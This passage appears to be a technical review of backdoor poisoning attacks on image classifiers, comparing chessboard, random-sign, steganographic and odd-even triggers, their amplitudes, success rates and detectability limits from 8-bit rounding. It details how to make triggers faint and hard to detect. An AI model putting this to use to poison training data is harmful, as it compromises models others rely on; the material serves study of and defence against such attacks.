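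Attacks with three source classes had the highest success rate in 11 of the 12 pairings of pattern and network. They also used the most poisoned images, 600 compared with 500 and 540 for the other two settings, so the number of source classes may not be the cause.

Poisoning hardly changed accuracy on clean images. Xiang and colleagues also trained each network six times without poisoned images, and its accuracy varied by about one percentage point between those runs. On average, the poisoned wide networks scored less than 0.1 points below the mean of those runs, and the compact ones scored about 0.4 points below it.

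They repeated the attacks with three source classes on two newer designs, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet. The table for these networks appears to swap attack success and clean accuracy, since it gives clean accuracies of up to 99.9 per cent for networks that reach only about 93 or 94 per cent without a backdoor. If they are swapped back, the chessboard succeeded 99.9 and 99.4 per cent of the time and the L 94.4 and 94.7 per cent, much as on the ResNets. The attacks would then have lowered clean accuracy by about 1.6 points on MobileNetV2 and nearly 2.5 points on DenseNet, which the victim would notice only by comparing the network with one trained on clean data.

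### What the networks learned

A network does not have to learn the whole trigger. When Xiang and colleagues reconstructed pattern E from one of the wide networks, they recovered only the topmost of its four pixels. This reconstruction succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time when added to clean test images, against 97.0 per cent for the full trigger, so the other three pixels had made the trigger more visible without making it work better.

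This also affects the comparison of norms. A single value changed by 80 to 96 grey levels has an L2 norm of 0.31 to 0.38, compared with 0.31 for the chessboard (pattern A). The paper does not report the amplitude of the reconstructed pixel. If it was about the same as in the original trigger, the part of E that the network used had an L2 norm only slightly larger than pattern A's, though its amplitude would still be much larger. The L2 norm of the full trigger is at least twice that of pattern A.

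In the detection paper, Xiang and colleagues also added the trigger to test images from the eight classes that were neither source nor target. Many networks assigned a large share of the images from some of these classes to the target class, an effect they call collateral damage. They attribute it to the resemblance between those classes and the source class. In a later paper, *L-RED*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) suggest that the network may learn the pattern separately from the source class. Both could be true, since a pattern learned on its own would work on any class, and more easily on classes that resemble the source.

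### Changing the amplitude

The 18 main attacks used each pattern at only one strength, so their results don't show how faint the cross or the L could be and still work, or whether a stronger L would have matched the chessboard. Xiang and colleagues varied the strength only for the chessboard, on the wide network with three source classes. The table includes the rate at 2 grey levels from the main test.

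| Amplitude in grey levels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, % | 93.5 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 |

Raising the perturbation from 1 grey level to 2 gained six points, and raising it further gained almost nothing. A mesh was clearly visible in the pictures at 7 and 9 grey levels. An attacker using this pattern therefore has little reason to go above 2 or 3.

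The detection paper includes a similar test of both kinds of pattern, though with fractional pixel values and only one network at each strength. Xiang and colleagues tried L2 norms from 0.01 to 0.5 for the chessboard and from 0.25 to 1.0 for the four pixels. The chessboard's success rate grew with its norm, while the four pixels' rate fluctuated at low norms and became steady only at higher ones.

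They think this was because the pixels were in random places. A changed pixel may be hard for the network to learn in a part of the picture where neighbouring values already vary a lot. A chessboard covers both smooth and textured areas, so it depends less on position. They settled on a norm of 0.2 for the chessboard, which gave a success rate of 95.9 per cent, and 0.6 for the four pixels, which gave 99.3 per cent.

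### Fewer poisoned images for a global pattern

The six-pattern test used the same numbers of poisoned images for every pattern, and most attacks had success rates close to 100 per cent, which can hide differences in how easily a network learns each pattern. *L-RED* shows these differences better because the number of poisoned images varies by pattern. In that paper, Xiang and colleagues used the lattice of pattern B at 2 grey levels instead of 3, and a 2 × 2 square in one randomly chosen channel at 50 grey levels instead of 80. Pixels again had 8-bit values. Each success rate in the table is an average over ten networks.

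| Source classes | Lattice: poisoned images | Lattice: success, % | Square: poisoned images | Square: success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 92.1 | 900 | 93.1 |
| 3 | 150 | 94.1 | 900 | 91.1 |
| 9 | 135 | 96.6 | 900 | 91.9 |

The lattice did about as well as the square or better, with at most a sixth as many poisoned images. Its perturbation was also smaller, with an L2 norm of 0.22 against 0.39 and a PSNR of 48.1 decibels against 43.0. Xiang and colleagues conclude that networks learn the global pattern more easily. The factor of six is only a rough guide, because they do not give the square's success rate with 150 images and the two triggers had different target classes.

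*MM-BD* (2022), a paper on detecting and disabling backdoors, reports that capping the outputs of individual neurons disabled a backdoor with a local trigger but not one with a chessboard trigger of 3 grey levels. The paper's likely explanation is that the chessboard changes the outputs of many neurons moderately, while a local pattern changes outputs more strongly. The cap would then limit the few extreme values caused by a local pattern but let through the many moderate ones caused by the chessboard.

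### Other shapes and larger pictures

Xiang and colleagues also ran single attacks on four other data sets in the reverse-engineering paper. They used a different trigger for each, so the rates do not rank the patterns:

| Pictures | Trigger | Amplitude | Success, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 6 × 6 chessboard patch in a corner | 25 | 96.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | One pixel in a corner | 50 | 91.7 |
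| German traffic signs | Yellow square, in red and green channels | 60 | 87.8 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | Chessboard over the whole image | 3 | 98.0 |

The clothing attack needed 900 poisoned images because a single pixel with such a small change is hard to learn from fewer, as Xiang and colleagues explain in *L-RED*. The chessboard also works on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and on which the network's clean accuracy is only about 72 per cent.

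Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios*, used a wider set of shapes. Their global patterns, the chessboard and the lattice (which they call "static"), both had an amplitude of 3 grey levels. Among the local patterns, the cross, the L and the single pixel changed all three channels of colour pictures by 50 grey levels, while the square and the X changed one channel by 50. A small patch of chessboard changed all three channels by only 5.

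Each network was trained to tell two classes apart, and each attack used a pattern drawn at random from the list. Averaged over all the patterns, the triggers succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, though the worst attack succeeded only 82.3 per cent of the time. The paper does not give a rate for each pattern, so it does not show whether the chessboard patch at 5 grey levels did as well as the stronger patterns.

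On the larger pictures of TinyImageNet, at 64 × 64 pixels, the average attack success rate was 93.9 per cent. Xiang and colleagues used random crops and flips on this dataset, and found that without them it was hard to plant an effective backdoor while keeping clean accuracy. On STL-10, at 96 × 96 pixels, the average was 98.8 per cent and the least successful attack reached 95.9 per cent. But poisoned images made up 28.6 per cent of the pictures labelled with the target class, against 9.1 per cent on CIFAR-10, so the high rate does not mean that faint triggers are easier to plant in larger pictures.

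## A random pattern over the whole image: why many tiny changes add up

The chessboard worked at 2 grey levels, although photographs vary by far more than that from place to place. The network could not have detected it from any single pixel, so it must have combined evidence from many. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) estimates how large the change to each pixel has to be, using a trigger made of random signs.

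### How to make the trigger

The attacker draws a plus or a minus at random for each cell of a grid, separately for red, green and blue. A plus raises the pixel value by m grey levels and a minus lowers it by m. Wang and colleagues then enlarge each cell into a block of pixels and mirror one half of the pattern onto the other. A block keeps its value under a slight blur, which would average out a pattern that changed at every pixel. Because of the mirroring, a left-to-right flip doesn't change the pattern. They add the same pattern to every poisoned image, except in a narrow border, and clip the result.

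The signs come from a cryptographic random number generator, so a defender cannot predict them. Whether a defender could try every possible pattern depends on the size of the picture. Wang and colleagues consider it impractical, but on MNIST, blocks of 4 × 4 pixels and mirroring leave only 18 independent signs. A defender who knew the layout would have 2¹⁸ = 262,144 patterns to try, which is not many for a computer.

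### A detector that adds up the pixels

The derivation starts with a simpler pattern in which each of the M changed values has its own random sign. Write tᵢ for the change to value i, which is either +m or −m. The detector multiplies each pixel value by the matching tᵢ and adds up the products:

S(x) = t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + t_M x_M

A single artificial neuron can compute this sum if its weights are a copy of the trigger. Adding the trigger to the picture raises the sum by a fixed amount, because tᵢ² equals m² whatever the sign:

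S(x + t) = S(x) + t₁² + … + t_M² = S(x) + m²M

The picture's own contribution, S(x), is noise. To estimate its size, Wang and colleagues assume that pixel values are independent of each other and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 255. The mean is then 127.5, the variance is 255²/12, and the mean of the squared value is

C = 127.5² + 255²/12 = 21,675

Each product tᵢxᵢ has a mean of zero over the random signs and a mean square of m²C. The variances of independent terms add, so S(x) has a standard deviation of m√(MC).

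The neuron's threshold sits halfway between the two cases, at m²M/2. For the detector to be right at a given rate, this distance must be at least z standard deviations of the noise:

m²M/2 ≥ z · m√(MC), and therefore m ≥ 2z√(C/M)

For a rate of 99.9 per cent, z is about 3.09. The same rate applies to clean pictures, so one in a thousand of them would set off the backdoor by accident.

On CIFAR-10, the pattern covers 28 × 28 pixels in three channels, or 2,352 values. With m = 4, the trigger adds 16 to the sum at each value, while the noise from the picture has a standard deviation of 589. Over all the values, the trigger adds 37,632 and the noise has a standard deviation of 28,560. The trigger's contribution grows by a factor of 2,352, but the noise grows only by a factor of √2,352, or about 48, because the picture's positive and negative terms partly cancel.

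The required amplitude is therefore inversely proportional to the square root of the number of values. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples the number of values, which halves the required amplitude. For a large enough image, the required amplitude is less than one grey level, and an 8-bit file cannot store a change that small.

### Results on three sets of pictures

Wang and colleagues put the trigger on 5 per cent of the training images and repeated each experiment with five random patterns. They used a small fully connected network for MNIST, and an 18-layer ResNet for both CIFAR-10 and a set of Belgian traffic signs at 224 × 224 pixels. The table compares the amplitudes they chose with 2z√(C/M), both in grey levels.

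| Pictures | Changed values | 2z√(C/M) | Amplitude used | Success, % | Clean accuracy lost, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 576 | 37.9 | 10 | 95.9–98.1 | 0.7–1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,352 | 18.8 | 4 | 95.3–97.6 | 0.5–2.4 |
| Belgian signs | 124,848 | 2.6 | 3 | 97.3–98.7 | 1.4–2.4 |

The five patterns gave similar results on each set, so the attacker doesn't need to find an especially good one. The success rates count every test image, including those already in the target class, but on CIFAR-10 including them adds at most about half a percentage point.

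The CIFAR-10 trigger is larger than the chessboard of 2 grey levels. Its L2 norm is 0.76 on the 0–1 scale, against 0.31 for the chessboard, and its PSNR is 37.3 decibels, against 45.1. Its coarser blocks also make it easier to see.

### Why 4 grey levels were enough on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues call their formula a lower bound on the amplitude, but the CIFAR-10 attack worked at about a fifth of it. The networks did fall short of 99.9 per cent, which explains some of the gap. Turning the formula round gives the success rate it predicts at each amplitude, and the prediction is still far too low:

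| Amplitude in grey levels | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success, % | 56.5 | 62.9 | 68.9 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 |
| Measured success, % | 92.5 | 91.3 | 92.1 | 95.3 | 93.8 | 96.5 |

One reason is that C is too large. Three quarters of it is 127.5², the square of the average brightness. This term matters only because a random pattern rarely has exactly as many pluses as minuses, which shifts the sum up or down. Once the attacker has fixed the pattern, the average shift is the same for every picture, so the neuron's threshold can offset it. C then reduces to the variance, 5,419, which halves the required amplitude on CIFAR-10 to 9.4 grey levels.

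Differences in brightness between pictures can still interfere with an unbalanced pattern. The same problem arises with digital watermarks, faint marks that software later looks for in a picture. Linnartz, Kalker and Depovere (1998) found in *Modelling the False Alarm and Missed Detection Rate for Electronic Watermarks* that even a small imbalance can make watermark detection much less reliable.

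The assumption of independent pixels is a bigger problem, because a pixel in a photograph usually resembles its neighbours. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, show that the average power of CIFAR-10 pictures is concentrated in broad areas of light and dark. According to *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (2021), power falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the spatial frequency, which leaves very little at the finest scales.

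Two neighbouring pixels are enough to show why this helps the attacker. Suppose each has variance σ² and the correlation between them is r. The variance of their difference is

Var(x₁ − x₂) = 2σ²(1 − r)

The difference between the two pixels has variance 2σ² if they are independent, but only 0.2σ² if their correlation r is 0.9. A trigger that raises one pixel by m and lowers the other by m changes the difference by 2m in both cases, so the attacker needs only about a third of the amplitude when the pixels are correlated.

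The detector with weights copied from the trigger makes no use of this. A better one gives more weight to kinds of variation that are rare in photographs. If Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the pixel values, the best linear detector for normally distributed noise has the weights Σ⁻¹t, and the condition becomes

√(tᵀΣ⁻¹t) ≥ 2z

If the pixels are independent, this becomes the earlier formula, with the variance in place of C. In watermarking research, *Performance analysis of spread spectrum modulation in data hiding* also shows that the simpler detector is not optimal without the original picture, which the network lacks too.

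In the pattern that Wang and colleagues used, neighbouring pixels inside a block have the same sign, so comparing them reveals nothing about the trigger. Comparing colour channels probably helps more, because red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together in photographs, while the trigger's sign is drawn at random for each channel separately. On average, differences between the channels make up two thirds of the trigger's squared size.

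Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, tested how a trigger's direction affects an attack on a ResNet-18 that classified images as aeroplanes or automobiles. They took 20 patterns from the covariances of CIFAR-10 images, ranging from the directions in which the images vary most to those in which they vary least, and gave every trigger an L2 norm of 0.5. The attack worked best in the directions of least variation. They also proved this for simpler classifiers.

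In earlier experiments by Truong and colleagues, a low-variance trigger did worse than a sine wave on CIFAR-10, which seems to conflict with this result. However, they matched the two patterns by visibility, while Flynn and colleagues kept the norm equal, which is the fairer test of the theory.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* that if clean images never vary in some direction, a trigger in that direction can succeed however small it is. MNIST comes close to meeting this condition because the corners of its images are always black. This may be part of the reason why 10 grey levels were enough on MNIST, even though clipping removes every negative change on a black background.

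### The correction for repeated blocks

Wang and colleagues have a second formula for the blocky pattern, and it gives much lower amplitudes. Each random sign appears in k pixels, where k counts both the block and its mirror image. For the 4 × 4 blocks on CIFAR-10, k is 32. They treat each group of k pixels as a single value with amplitude km. There are M/k such groups, so

km ≥ 2z√(C/(M/k)), and therefore m ≥ (2z/√k) · √(C/M)

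For CIFAR-10, this lowers the bound from 18.8 grey levels to 3.3. The paper gives 2.94, and its figures for the other two sets are also about a tenth below the formula's. An amplitude of 4 then seems to confirm the theory.

The step appears to be wrong. Adding up k pixels multiplies the trigger's contribution by k, but it also adds the noise of k pixels, and the formula includes the noise of only one. If the pixels are independent, the noise variance of a group is k times larger. Putting kC in place of C gives

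km ≥ 2z√(kC/(M/k)) = 2zk√(C/M)

The k cancels, leaving the original bound. In photographs, the pixels of a block also tend to be bright or dark together. Their noise therefore adds up even faster, so the simple detector needs a larger amplitude for blocks than for single pixels. Linnartz and colleagues likewise found that the reliability of watermark detection depends significantly on how similar neighbouring parts of the mark are.

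So it is probably a coincidence that 2.94 and 4 are close. Blocks help the trigger survive blurring, but they don't make it easier for a linear detector to find.

### Larger pictures

The traffic-sign pattern changes 53 times as many values as the CIFAR-10 pattern, so by the first formula it should need only about a seventh of the amplitude. But at 2 grey levels, the attack succeeded about as often on the signs (90.7 per cent) as on CIFAR-10 (91.3 per cent), while the formula predicts 99.2 per cent for the signs. Success on the signs reached 98.6 per cent at 3 grey levels and 99.6 per cent at 5.

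This is a poor test of the effect of resolution, because the larger images also had a coarser pattern. The blocks on the traffic-sign images were 14 pixels wide, so the number of independent plus or minus signs rose only from about 70 on CIFAR-10 to about 320.

The network also had fewer poisoned images to learn from. The formula assumes a detector whose weights already match the trigger, but a real network has to learn those weights from the poisoned images. One simple way to estimate the trigger would be to compare the average poisoned image with the average clean one. Under the assumptions of the derivation, 2,500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images would give each value of the trigger to within about 1.5 grey levels. With the 228 poisoned traffic signs, the error would be about 4.9 grey levels, which is larger than the trigger itself. A larger image makes a faint trigger easier to detect once the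 network has learned it, but the network may need more poisoned images to learn it.

### Patterns of a few pixels

The quantity m√M in the formula is the trigger's L2 norm. If pixels were independent, only this norm would matter, and a local pattern would be as easy to detect as a global one of equal norm. With the average brightness taken out, the norm would have to be at least 455 grey levels. A pattern of k values would then need an amplitude of 455/√k:

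| Changed values | Required amplitude in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 4 | 227 |
| 12 | 131 |
| 2,352 | 9.4 |

A local pattern has only a few pixel changes to add up, so each must be large. The square that Xiang and colleagues used changed its pixels by 80 grey levels and usually succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. In an experiment by Wang, Kundu and colleagues, a corner patch on CIFAR-10 succeeded 87 per cent of the time at a pixel value of 15 and 99 per cent at 30. The smoothness of photographs also helps local patterns, because a changed pixel stands out from its neighbours.

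On small images, a faint patch can work as well as the random pattern. Wang and colleagues made the BadNets patch 90 per cent transparent, which limits the change to about 26 grey levels. On CIFAR-10, the patch succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time, compared with 95.3 per cent for their own trigger at 4 grey levels, and was less visible by both SSIM and LPIPS. On the larger traffic sign images, their trigger succeeded more often than the patch and was less visible.

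Strengthening a local trigger during training helps only up to a point. Flynn and colleagues used a 2 × 2 pixel patch in all three channels and kept its norm at 0.5 in the test images, or about 37 grey levels per value. As they strengthened it in the training images, the success rate rose and then fell. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images easy to classify, so the network can fit them with only a small weight on the trigger, and the weaker trigger in the test images then has too little effect. This may also be why the noise Chen and colleagues used usually failed when they blended it in at a ratio of 0.2 for training and 0.1 for testing.

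## Triggers of one grey level and the limit set by 8-bit pixels

For a large enough image, the formula for the random pattern requires an amplitude below one grey level, which an 8-bit file cannot store. An attacker who wants a trigger fainter than a one-level change to every value has to change fewer values.

### Rounding

Suppose an attacker adds 0.4 to a stored pixel value of 100 and saves the picture. The software rounds 100.4 back to 100, and the change is gone. For any whole number x,

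round(x + v) = x whenever |v| < 0.5

Changes between 0.5 and 1.5 become exactly 1. The smallest non-zero amplitude is therefore one grey level, or 1/255 on the 0–1 scale.

Some software cuts off the decimals instead, which *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists as another standard method. This turns 100.9 into 100 and 99.9 into 99, so a small increase to a pixel at 100 disappears, while a small decrease lowers it by a whole level.

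The limit comes from the file format, since the network computes with decimals. According to Zhu and colleagues, the formats most common in AI work (JPEG, PNG and BMP) store whole numbers, while TIFF and OpenEXR can hold decimals. A PNG file can use 16 bits per value, which makes the steps 257 times finer, but an attacker who adds pictures to an 8-bit dataset has to use 8 bits.

Fractional changes can partly survive if the attacker adds them before the picture is first rounded. Shrinking a photograph, for example, averages neighbouring pixels and gives values such as 100.3. Adding 0.4 before rounding pushes about 40 per cent of the values over the next rounding threshold, so each value changes by 0 or 1 and the average change is about 0.4.

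Blending with a ratio of a changes each pixel value by at most 255a grey levels, so rounding removes the entire change from a stored picture when a is below 1/510, or about 0.002. At higher ratios, rounding still removes the change wherever the two pictures are similar. At the ratio of 0.02 that Chen and colleagues used in training, a value changes only if it differs from the cartoon's by at least 25 levels.

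### Clipping

Clipping removes positive changes to pixel values of 255 and negative changes to values of 0. The effect is strongest on MNIST digits, because about four fifths of each picture is pure black. On this black background, the random pattern that Wang and colleagues used loses all its negative changes, which halves the squared change there. Subtracting one grey level from every value would alter only the strokes of the digit.

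Clipping is also irreversible. Xiang and colleagues point out in the reverse-engineering paper that subtracting an added pattern restores the picture exactly if no value was clipped. But a pixel at 255 stays at 255 when the attacker adds 1, then drops to 254 when a defender subtracts 1.

### How faint one grey level is

If every value in a picture changes by 1, the mean squared change is 1, and

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / 1) = 48.1 dB

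for a picture of any size. Replacing the lowest bit of every value is fainter. The lowest bit is the last digit of a number written in binary, 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones. Overwriting it changes the value by 1 if the new digit differs from the old one and leaves it alone otherwise. In a typical photograph the digits differ about half the time, so the mean squared change is 0.5 and the PSNR is 51.1 decibels.

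| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | Values changed | L2, 0–1 scale | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value by 1 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 48.1 dB |
| Chessboard of amplitude 1 | 1,536 | 0.15 | 51.1 dB |
| Lowest bit of every value replaced | about 1,536 | 0.15 | 51.1 dB |
| A single value by 1 | 1 | 0.004 | 83.0 dB |

An ordinary network can learn a trigger this faint, as the one-level chessboard showed with its success rate of 93.5 per cent.

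### Text in the lowest bits

Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent, and its best-known method is to overwrite the lowest bits of a picture. Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* to hide a text that served as the trigger. They repeated the word "Apple" 100 times, turned each of the 500 characters into eight bits, and wrote the bits in order into the lowest bits of the picture's values. A value of 142 becomes 143 if the next bit of the text is 1, and stays at 142 if it is 0.

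The 500-character text was too long to fit in the lowest bits of a CIFAR-10 picture. It needs 4,000 bits, and the picture has only 3,072 values, enough for 384 characters at one bit per value. The method then goes back to the beginning of the picture and overwrites the second-lowest bits, so a value can change by up to 3 in total. The table shows how much of the picture a text of each length overwrites. The PSNR figures are estimates calculated as if the text's bits were random.

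| Characters | Lowest bits overwritten | Second-lowest bits overwritten | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,600 | 0 | 54.0 dB |
| 500 | 3,072 | 928 | 47.7 dB |
| 600 | 3,072 | 1,728 | 46.0 dB |

Li and colleagues took a network already trained on clean pictures and retrained it on poisoned data. Retraining took 300 passes through the data to converge with a 200-character trigger, but only 11 with a 600-character one. The trigger that the network learned quickly therefore extended well into the second bit.

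With 500 characters of hidden text, poisoning 4 per cent of the source class on CIFAR-10 gave a success rate of 96.6 per cent. On German traffic signs, three attacks had success rates of 92.6 to 98.9 per cent. As a control, Li and colleagues changed the same labels without hiding any text, and the success rates fell to between 0 and 2 per cent, so the networks were responding to the bits that encoded the text.

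Results on MNIST were more mixed. Across all 90 pairs of source and target digits, the least successful attack, which made the classifier read a 2 as a 6, worked 68 per cent of the time. It is unclear how faint the trigger was. A greyscale digit has only 784 pixel values, so encoding 500 characters would take more than five bits of each value, but the paper sets a limit of four. Either the text was cut short or the changes were much larger than one grey level.

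Wang and colleagues point out that a defender can easily destroy a lowest-bit trigger by filling the lowest bits with random digits, a change nobody will see. The same treatment does not remove the one-level chessboard, although the two triggers have the same PSNR. Adding 1 to an odd number carries into the next bit, as when 101 becomes 102. After randomisation, 101 becomes 100 or 101, and 102 becomes 102 or 103, an average difference of 2. For even numbers the average difference is 0. Over the whole picture, the chessboard therefore keeps its average height of 1, with some added noise.

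### The odd-even trigger

In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2024), an image carries the trigger when almost all of its pixel values are even. The trigger has no shape or position, and adding it changes no value by more than 1.

The software computes these numbers by dividing each stored pixel value by 255, as PyTorch does, then multiplying by 10,000 and rounding. A stored value of 129 becomes 5,059, which is odd, so the attacker raises the stored value to 130, which becomes 5,098.

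The factor of 10,000 makes such a repair possible for every value. One grey level becomes 10,000/255 ≈ 39.2, so neighbouring levels differ by 39 or occasionally by 40. A difference of 39 switches between odd and even, and two differences of 40 never occur in a row, so every odd number has at least one even neighbour. With a factor of 1,000, neighbouring levels would usually differ by 4, so long runs of them would be all odd or all even.

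About half the values in a photograph are already even by this count, so the attacker changes the other half. This fits the PSNRs Ma and colleagues measured, all above 50 decibels.

The network does not learn the rule from poisoned images. The attacker takes a trained network and adds a connection that runs from the input picture directly to a late layer, bypassing everything in between. The connection computes

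A = exp( α · ( Σ (1 + cos πxᵢ)/2 − β ) )

where xᵢ are the scaled and rounded values. Each term in the sum is 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, so the sum counts the even numbers. The attacker sets β to, say, 90 per cent of all the values. Below that count A is close to zero, and above it A is huge and swamps the features that the network would normally use.

An ordinary photograph will hardly ever reach the 90 per cent threshold by chance. On CIFAR-10 the expected count is about 1,536 and the threshold would be 2,765. Pictures with large black or white areas are more likely to reach it, because 0 and 255 both give even numbers. A clean MNIST digit, which is four fifths black, would come close to the threshold without any trigger.

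Ma and colleagues report how far accuracy fell, but not how often the network chose a target class. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 81 per cent without triggers, 73 per cent when all the pictures of one class carried the trigger, and 41 per cent when all the pictures of five classes did. Misclassifying every triggered picture would lower accuracy by about 8 points per class, so the network must have misclassified nearly all of them. An attack that only causes errors is weaker than a backdoor that makes the network choose the attacker's target class.

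It also depends on how the victim prepares the images, because normalising them changes the count of even numbers. Ma and colleagues therefore search for a multiplier that makes the positive values all even or all odd again. This worked on CIFAR-10 but not on MNIST or on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

### Why training may not find parity

Ma and colleagues also tried the odd-even trigger in an ordinary poisoning attack. They added it to 10 or 20 per cent of the training pictures, changed the labels of those pictures to the target class and trained an unmodified network. The attack success rate fell as training went on. A likely reason is that the relabelling made the target class common, so the network predicted it often at first and less often as it learned to recognise the pictures.

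Text in the lowest bits worked where this failed because the text puts the same bit in the same place in every picture. Where that bit is 1, the pixel value rises by half a grey level on average, and where it is 0, the value falls by half a level. Averaged over many pictures, the hidden text is therefore a fixed additive pattern with an amplitude of 0.5. A weighted sum of pixel values can detect this pattern, so the network does not have to work out whether any value is odd or even. This may also explain why longer texts were easier to learn, since going from 200 to 600 characters raises the L2 norm of the average pattern from about 20 grey levels to about 50.

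The odd-even trigger brightens the whole picture by less than half a grey level on average. This leaves no such pattern and looks like any slightly brighter photograph. To detect the trigger, the network would have to learn to tell whether each pixel value is odd or even.

Parity is difficult for a neural network to compute because it keeps switching between even and odd as brightness rises from 0 to 255. A common type of neuron outputs zero up to some threshold and then rises in a straight line, so it adds one bend to the network's response. A single layer would need about 250 of these neurons, each with its bend in exactly the right place, to follow the parity of one pixel value. A deep network can use fewer by repeatedly folding the scale in half, but it still has to place every fold precisely.

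Training would have to reach this arrangement through small improvements, and there may be none at the start. An untrained network responds almost identically to pixel values of 100 and 101, so any adjustment that raises its score for even values also raises its score for odd values. Rotating or resizing the training images makes learning harder still, because both operations replace each value with an average of its neighbours. Flips and whole-pixel crops don't cause this problem.

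Networks designed for the task can learn to detect changes of one grey level. *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (Bonnet, Furon and Bas, 2020) describes such networks, which are used to detect steganography. They avoid pooling, the averaging step that most classifiers use, because it removes fine detail. They also need very large training sets and training that moves from easy examples to hard ones. A victim who trains an ordinary classifier does not use this design or this kind of training.

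### The same energy in fewer steps

Whole-number pixels limit how an attacker can spread a change, but they hardly limit its total size. In the linear-detector model, only a trigger's L2 norm matters. The squared norm, or energy, of a change of amplitude m to all M values is Mm². If m is less than 1, the attacker can get the same energy by changing only k values by a full grey level each:

k · 1² = M · m²

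A trigger that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by half a grey level has an energy (the sum of the squared changes) of 768. An 8-bit image file cannot store half levels, but it can store a trigger of the same energy that changes 768 values by one level each.

Amplitudes between 1 and 2 work the same way. The chessboard in the detection paper raised 1,536 values by 1.3 grey levels, for an energy of 2,601. Raising 355 of those values by 2 and the other 1,181 by 1 gives the same energy using only whole grey levels.

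The first formula by Wang and colleagues gives a required norm of about 910 grey levels. Changing every value by one level reaches this norm in a colour picture of about 525 × 525 pixels, which has about 828,000 values. In larger pictures the attacker still needs about 828,000 one-level changes, but they affect a smaller share of the values. The share is a quarter at 1,050 × 1,050 pixels and 2.3 per cent in a photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels, where the PSNR is 64.5 decibels.

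The exact figures are not very reliable. Removing the average brightness halves the required norm, which moves the crossing point to about 263 × 263 pixels, and the one-level chessboard worked on CIFAR-10 with only 1,536 changes. Changes are also easier to hide in some parts of a real photograph than in others. But even if the figures are off, a required amplitude below one grey level does not stop an attacker who can leave most values unchanged.

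In *Imperceptible Backdoor Attack*, Zhong, Qian and Zhang (2022) built a trigger that changes each value in the picture by −1, 0 or +1. They wanted a neural network to design the trigger, but such a network produces decimals, and they judged that the rounding error would be too large for changes this small. They therefore had the network produce two probabilities for each value, one for raising it by 1 and one for lowering it by 1. A random draw then determines each change, so the changes are always whole numbers.

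Zhong and colleagues trained this generator together with the classifier and penalised it for every change it made. On traffic signs of 128 × 128 pixels, the generator altered 0.73 per cent of the values, or about 360 of 49,152, which gives an L2 norm of about 19 grey levels and a PSNR of about 69.5 decibels. The attack succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time. On faces, the generator altered about 2.2 per cent of the values, and the attack succeeded just under 100 per cent of the time.

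These triggers are far fainter than the chessboard, but Zhong and colleagues assume a far more powerful attacker, who runs the training and uses a generator to compute a different trigger for every picture. An attacker who can only add poisoned pictures to someone else's dataset cannot adapt the classifier to the trigger in this way.

### Rounding in research on adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples encountered the rounding problem earlier. Rounding hardly mattered in the first attacks, because a typical change was a tenth of the scale, or about 25 grey levels. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found much smaller changes, so they had to take rounding into account. They computed each change in decimals, rounded the picture to whole grey levels and checked whether the classifier still got it wrong. If rounding had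 spoiled the attack, they searched the neighbouring whole-number pictures by changing one value at a time, and this search never failed. In one case, they made a network misclassify photographs by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, calculated how rounding affects a random change of a given L2 norm. Rounding adds a little noise to a large change, making its norm slightly larger, but removes nearly all of a small one. For 299 × 299 colour images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this near-total loss occurs at norms below about 0.1, where a typical value changes by only a twentieth of a grey level.

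They then compared several ways of rounding in their own attack, which moves the picture towards a misclassification in many small steps. All the versions in the table fooled the classifier essentially every time, but they needed changes of different sizes.

| When the attack rounds | Average L2 after 20 steps | Average L2 after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Once, at the end | 1.44 | 1.43 |
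| After every step | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| After every step, with adjusted step lengths | 0.35 | 0.28 |

Rounding after every step works better because the next step can correct the rounding error. Even so, the best whole-number version needed a norm of 0.28, against 0.16 with decimals. A norm of 0.28 is about 71 grey levels, equivalent to changing some 5,100 values by 1, or 1.9 per cent of the values in the picture. On MNIST, where the changes were larger and the pictures smaller, Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference between whole numbers and decimals.

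Later methods choose which whole number to round each value to. For a change of 0.4, Bonnet and colleagues consider both 0 and 1, and weigh how much each would help to fool the classifier against how easily a detector of hidden messages would notice it. A value that matters little to the classifier can return to its original level, while one that matters a lot gets the full step. Zhu and colleagues decide which way to round using the classifier's gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering a value helps the attack.

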